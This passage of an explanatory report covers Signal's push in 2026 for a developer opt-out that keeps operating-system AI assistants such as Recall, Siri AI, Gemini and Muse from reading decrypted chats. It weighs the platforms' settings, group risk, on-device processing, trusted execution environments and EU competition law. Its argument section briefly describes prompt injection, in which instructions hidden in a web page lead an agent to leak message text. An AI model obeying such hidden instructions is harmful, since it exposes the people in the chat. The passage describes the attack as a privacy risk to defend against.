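An assistant may also be able to read files that are already on the device. Whittaker acknowledges this and calls Signal's remedy incomplete. If Ben saves a photo from the chat to his Downloads folder, it becomes an ordinary file, and neither Screen security nor a disappearing-message timer applies to it.

Apple has made it harder for programs on Macs to read other apps' private folders. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* reports that macOS 27, named Golden Gate, by default denies programs access to the data containers of other developers' apps. Earlier versions asked the user for permission when a program tried to open one, but now the user has to change a setting to allow it. These containers belong to apps that run in Apple's sandbox, which confines each app to its own area. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*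 reports that the system also protects the data folders of a hand-picked group of apps outside the sandbox, including Firefox, whose profile folder Terminal could no longer open. These rules protect the files an app keeps for itself and would not cover the photo in Ben's Downloads folder.

Ana's settings do not cover Ben's devices, where he may have turned off the block to take a screenshot or given Muse access to his notifications. In *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, published on the cybersecurity news site Cybernews before the Reuters tests, Krištopaitytė (2026) raised a similar concern that Muse could build up a memory of its users' friends, family and contacts, including people who had never used it. Signal's defaults now protect Ana on Ben's iPhone as well as his Windows laptop, but not on a device where Signal has no block or Ben has switched it off.

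| Platform | Route to the messages | Signal's measure | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Recall snapshots | Capture-exclusion flag, on by default | The user or malicious code can turn it off |
| iOS 27 | Onscreen Awareness | Block Siri AI, on by default | The user can turn it off |
| Android | Assistants reading the screen | Screen security when Signal detects an assistant | Assistants that Signal does not detect |
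| iOS and Android | Notification text | Option to hide the sender and message | The user has to choose it |
| macOS | Accessibility and screenshot permissions | None | Depends on what the Mac's owner allows |
| All | Saved files | None in the November update | Depends on the system's file permissions |
| All | Other participants' devices | The defaults above, where they exist | One unprotected device exposes the chat |

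## Who should decide what an operating system's AI may read

Signal wants app makers to be able to keep OS-level AI out of their apps for all their users at once. Apple and Google give each phone's owner a few settings, and the two companies decide what those settings cover. Neither approach requires anyone to ask Ana whether the AI on Ben's phone may read the messages she sends him. Signal's proposal would let her choice of a private messenger stand in for her consent, while the companies' settings let Ben decide for both of them.

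### Signal's demands in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, jlund asked operating-system makers for tools that would let developers deny OS-level AI access to sensitive content in their apps. By November 2026, Whittaker had turned this request into two specific demands of Apple, Google and Microsoft.

Whittaker first asks for a developer opt-out that would let an app's maker keep OS-level AI out of the app for all its users. It would cover screen reading, stored files, notifications and the programming interfaces through which apps and the operating system exchange data. Blocking only screen reading would be of limited use, because an assistant could still read the same message in a notification. She also wants the opt-out to leave the app's main functions intact, so that developers no longer have to disable screenshots to keep an assistant out.

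Her other demand is for technical documentation of how the agents access and process data. Before iOS 27, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had already been unable to find an explanation of what Google collects when Gemini reads notifications through a feature called Utilities. Google replied that it "builds technical data protections" and gives users tools to control Gemini. EFF concluded that nothing technical prevented Google from accessing the text, but Google's reply is too vague to confirm or refute that.

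Internet Safety Labs, which supports Signal's campaign, doubts that transparency will help much with agents whose behavior is hard to predict. It still considers such remedies valuable, but calls them "band-aids". Signal could learn from documentation which data an agent can reach, even though it could not learn what the agent will do next.

In Whittaker's text, developers would control the opt-out, but some accounts blur this. Smalley wrote that Whittaker wanted an easy way for users to opt out. In CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*, Nabil Benamar, a professor at Moulay Ismail University in Morocco, describes settings that developers would receive and users would operate.

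### The "blood-brain barrier" argument

In the 2025 post, jlund warned that AI agents could "break the blood-brain barrier" between apps and operating systems. The blood-brain barrier is a lining of cells that keeps many substances in the blood from reaching the brain. Whittaker has since developed the comparison in an interview reported by *CyberInsider*. In *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging*, she made a similar case to Nolan (2025) against agents in operating systems, without using the comparison.

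1. An agent that organizes an evening with friends needs the user's calendar, browser, payment card and messages.
2. To work across all of these, it needs permissions close to those of the operating system itself.
3. Those permissions let it read Signal messages after the app has decrypted them.
4. Anyone who takes over or tricks the agent can then reach the messages too. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other content that the agent reads.
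5. Signal can no longer guarantee privacy on its own, however good its encryption is.

The fourth step is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on Apple, Google or Microsoft acting in bad faith. Even an honest company's agent can follow malicious instructions on a web page. The metaphor is less exact, because Windows has always had to handle the readable text to display it. Signal has therefore always relied on the makers of operating systems to leave that text alone. Those companies are now building products that use it, which makes Signal's dependence on them much riskier.

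Signal has limited power to force a change. jlund warned in 2025 that Signal would stop supporting platforms that became unsuitable for private apps. Whittaker has also said that Signal would leave the European Union rather than obey a law requiring it to weaken its encryption, according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. In her November 2026 post, she calls the new agents an "existential threat" but does not repeat the warning about leaving platforms. Signal could abandon Windows and keep its phone apps, but it would lose almost all its users if it abandoned both iOS and Android.

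### What Apple and Google let users choose

In iOS 27.2, Apple let users exclude apps from Siri AI. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed the change. EFF had campaigned for a simple setting that would keep the system's AI out of a chosen app, even if the user lost some features. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, adding an app to the Excluded Apps list stops Siri from taking actions in the app, using information the app contributes to personalize answers, or using the app's data to make suggestions elsewhere.

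Google offers coarser controls. Its *Use screen actions to chat with the Gemini mobile app* describes two switches under Screen context, one for text on the screen and one for screenshots. When the feature is on, Gemini can infer when a request requires the screen's contents.

*Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, compares the iPhone and Android. Once Ben excludes Signal on his iPhone, he cannot call up Siri to ask about a chat on the screen. On Android, he can turn off screen context only for all apps at once, so protecting Ana's messages would also disable the feature in maps and web pages. The switches don't affect requests he makes by hand through "Ask about…". Apple also offers the exclusion on Macs, where Signal has no block and can only advise people to use Apple's list.

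Apple's list improves on Signal's own block because it restricts Siri without disabling Ben's screenshots. It falls short of a developer opt-out because Signal cannot fill it in for him. It also restricts only Siri, so it would not stop an agent from another company, such as Muse, that already has its own permissions.

EFF argues more broadly in its campaign material that system-level AI should never access encrypted conversations unless the user opts in. Benamar also wants AI access to be off by default. He points out that Google gave Gemini access to WhatsApp on Android by default in July 2025, and that many users learned of it only from an email. The main attraction of Signal's proposal is that an opt-in rule would protect people who never open their settings. The person using the device would still decide whether the AI may read their conversations.

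The operating-system vendor has the most power in all of these arrangements, since it creates the settings, chooses the defaults and decides what each switch covers. That power can be useful. For example, Apple could protect every private messenger with a single change, including those whose makers lack the staff to investigate iOS. But Apple, Google and Microsoft also make the assistants, which become more capable as they read more apps, so these companies have a reason to leave access on.

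### Why one careful user may not be enough

*Wie KI-Assistenten verschlüsselte Messenger unsicher machen* (Reuter, 2026) describes a family chat that stops being private when an uncle has his AI assistant summarize it. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone in it will do this.

Suppose that Ana belongs to a group with 10 other members, and that each of them independently has a 10% chance of exposing the chat to an assistant. These figures are illustrative and do not come from a survey. The chance that a given member keeps the chat private is 0.9, and the chance that all 10 do is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one exposes it is therefore:

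1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

The formula doesn't include Ana's own settings, so even if she excluded Signal from every assistant on her phone, the risk from the other members would still be 65%. With 29 other members, it would be about 95%.

A default affects every member at once. If Signal could set one that cut each person's chance to 1%, the risk in the smaller group would fall to about 10%, even though members could still override it. The starting figure is too high for many real groups because it assumes that members choose independently, while relatives and colleagues often use similar phones and follow the same advice. If all 10 always made the same choice, the chance of exposure without the default would be only 10%.

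### Whether local processing answers the objection

Microsoft defends Recall partly by arguing that its data stays on the computer, and Apple handles some Siri requests on the device. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, consider AI features less concerning when all the computing happens on the device. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* treats local processing as the baseline for anyone who wants AI in their chats.

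Local processing removes one serious risk. If a phone summarizes a chat without sending it anywhere, the assistant's maker receives no copy that it could read, lose in a breach or hand to the police. EFF notes that Apple already generates notification summaries this way.

On-device processing does not prevent the device from keeping a second copy of a message. The first version of Recall stored its archive locally, and ordinary malware could still take it. A prompt injection can also make an agent that runs on the phone send text out through a browser or email app. The sender of a message still has no say in what the recipient's phone does with it. EFF wants companies to offer an "on-device only" mode, which Samsung already does, so that users don't have to work out where each request goes.

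### What a trusted execution environment can guarantee

Many AI requests need more computing power than a phone has. Researchers can compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but *AI Assistants* describes those methods as needing far too much computation for today's AI models. Companies have instead turned to trusted execution environments (TEEs), the isolated server hardware behind confidential computing.

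The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lists three guarantees that such a system must provide at the same time: nobody can copy the data off the machine, the machine runs exactly the software the user expects, and the user's device can obtain proof of this. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains how the proof, called attestation, works in a typical service.

1. The provider publishes its server software and a digital fingerprint of the finished program.
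2. The server's hardware signs a certificate that identifies the program it is running.
3. The user's device checks the certificate, then encrypts the request so that only that program can read it.
4. Public logs keep the certificates, so auditors can check later what ran on a given day.

Apple promises that its version, Private Cloud Compute, does not store Siri requests or their data, or make that data accessible to Apple. That promise is strong, but it covers only part of what Siri does. According to Apple's privacy page, the company stores search requests made through Siri and uses them to improve its services unless the user turns this off. If Ben asks Siri to look up a restaurant that Ana suggested, Apple may store the restaurant's name as part of that search.

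TEEs can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an outside audit of a WhatsApp message-summary system that runs in TEEs. The audit found several vulnerabilities that compromised the system's privacy model, and Meta patched them all. This is evidence for both sides, because specialists found the vulnerabilities before the system launched, but each component that the attestation failed to measure was a possible way in for attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Can bots read your encrypted messages* concludes that TEEs cannot provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption.

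Portnoy and Klosowski set the limit earlier in the process because nobody can guarantee what happens to messages once they reach a phone. Klosowski added in October that content from secure messengers may leave a device without the user's knowledge, even with the protections built into cloud systems.

Whittaker objects that with confidential computing the provider still sets the terms, which would be true even if the hardware were perfect. Attestation can prove that Apple's server is running a particular program, but it cannot show that Ana or Signal agreed to send the message there. Apple writes the program and can replace it with one that does more.

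Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, runs Confer, an AI chat service that relies on TEEs to keep conversations from its operator. He says that only users can read their chats (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). His use of TEEs does not contradict Whittaker. Confer's users choose what to type, so the TEE protects something they have decided to send. But a phone assistant that reads the screen may take Ana's messages because they happened to be next to what Ben was asking about.

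### The case against a developer opt-out

Nolan found mixed demand for AI in messaging apps, with some interest in translation and summaries, so Whittaker's claim to Nolan that "no one wants AI in their messaging app" is too strong. If Ana writes in Portuguese and Ben struggles to read it, an assistant that translates the chat on his screen is useful. Keverenge (2026), in *Signal is blocking screenshots to prevent Gemini and Siri AI from scanning*, notes that Gemini can already order food and book rides in other companies' apps.

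Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, predicted that Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, would do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wants what. Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, replied that such access to Signal would amount to "a kind of a backdoor". A backdoor normally gives access to someone the user has not authorized, so the word fits poorly for a user who knowingly asked for the service, but better for relatives in the chat who may not know about it.

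Recipients could always pass on what they received. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green distinguishes the technical guarantee that a message is delivered securely from any promise about what happens to it afterward. Tech Policy Press notes that pasting one's messages into a chatbot does not strictly violate end-to-end encryption, though it may breach the other person's confidence. When Ana messages Ben, she has always had to trust him, and no opt-out would change that. But Ben must take more care to keep her confidence when he has an assistant, because it can capture everything on his screen while he is thinking about something else, whereas he has to choose to forward a message.

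The companies also argue that users have consented. Meta told reporters that its AI features in messaging work only when users choose them, and that its assistant cannot read messages unless someone sends them to it. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes a permission that users must grant before Gemini can read and operate other apps, and can later withdraw. Apple treats the use of Siri as agreement to its data terms. Such consent is a reasonable basis for processing a user's own words, but a weaker one for processing the words of the people they talk to, who never saw the user's settings.

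*Trustworthy privacy for AI*, a newsletter article on EU technology regulation, argues for opening Apple's AI models further to other developers, including those in Private Cloud Compute. It argues that this need not create much more risk than people already accept when they give apps access to their data. Although the article is about Apple's models rather than Signal's demand, Signal has to answer the view it represents, that good safeguards are a better response to the risk than closing apps to AI.

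The most difficult objection for Signal is that any app could claim the developer opt-out. A shop could stop a user's assistant from comparing prices, and Meta could keep Gemini out of WhatsApp while offering its own AI there. Signal has complained about DRM that works against users, and an opt-out that nobody could override would give every app maker a similar power over users' phones.

Signal could meet much of this objection by asking for a default that users can change, which is how its own blocks on Windows, iPhones and Android work. Whittaker does not specify in her post whether users could override the developer opt-out.

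### The conflict with European competition law

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the largest technology platforms to open some of their features to competitors. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* that it would not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU when iOS 27 launched. According to Apple, regulators wanted it to give rival assistants direct access to users' private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI became available. Apple had proposed giving rivals the same features through an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, with an 18-month period to introduce it. It says the European Commission rejected every proposal. This is Apple's own account, and the company has a commercial interest in the negotiation.

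Apple's warnings about rival assistants closely resemble Whittaker's warnings about Apple's assistant. Apple objects to letting AI systems read and send messages and act in any app, and it cites research in which attackers hijacked such systems to steal data. Apple regards its own design as the safeguard, while Whittaker wants protection that doesn't depend on the vendor.

A developer opt-out that applied equally to Siri AI and its competitors could make the dispute easier to resolve, because Signal would be the one refusing access and Apple would not be favoring its own product. An opt-out from Siri AI alone would leave Signal's chats open to any rival that the law allows in. Apple's June plan kept Siri AI off European users' iPhones, where Signal now has a block, but made it available on their Macs, where Signal has none.

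### How the companies have responded

None of the three companies has publicly accepted Signal's demands. When Smalley asked about the November announcement, Microsoft and Google declined to comment and Apple did not immediately respond. Apple's exclusion list, which came out before Signal's announcement, gives users the control EFF asked for but does not give developers the opt-out Signal wants.

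Whittaker reports more progress in private talks. She says she is "cautiously optimistic" because some major operating-system makers, "like Google and Apple", are discussing with Signal how their AI should treat privacy-sensitive apps. She hopes for a standard approach across the industry but gives no terms or timetable, and she does not mention Microsoft as a participant.
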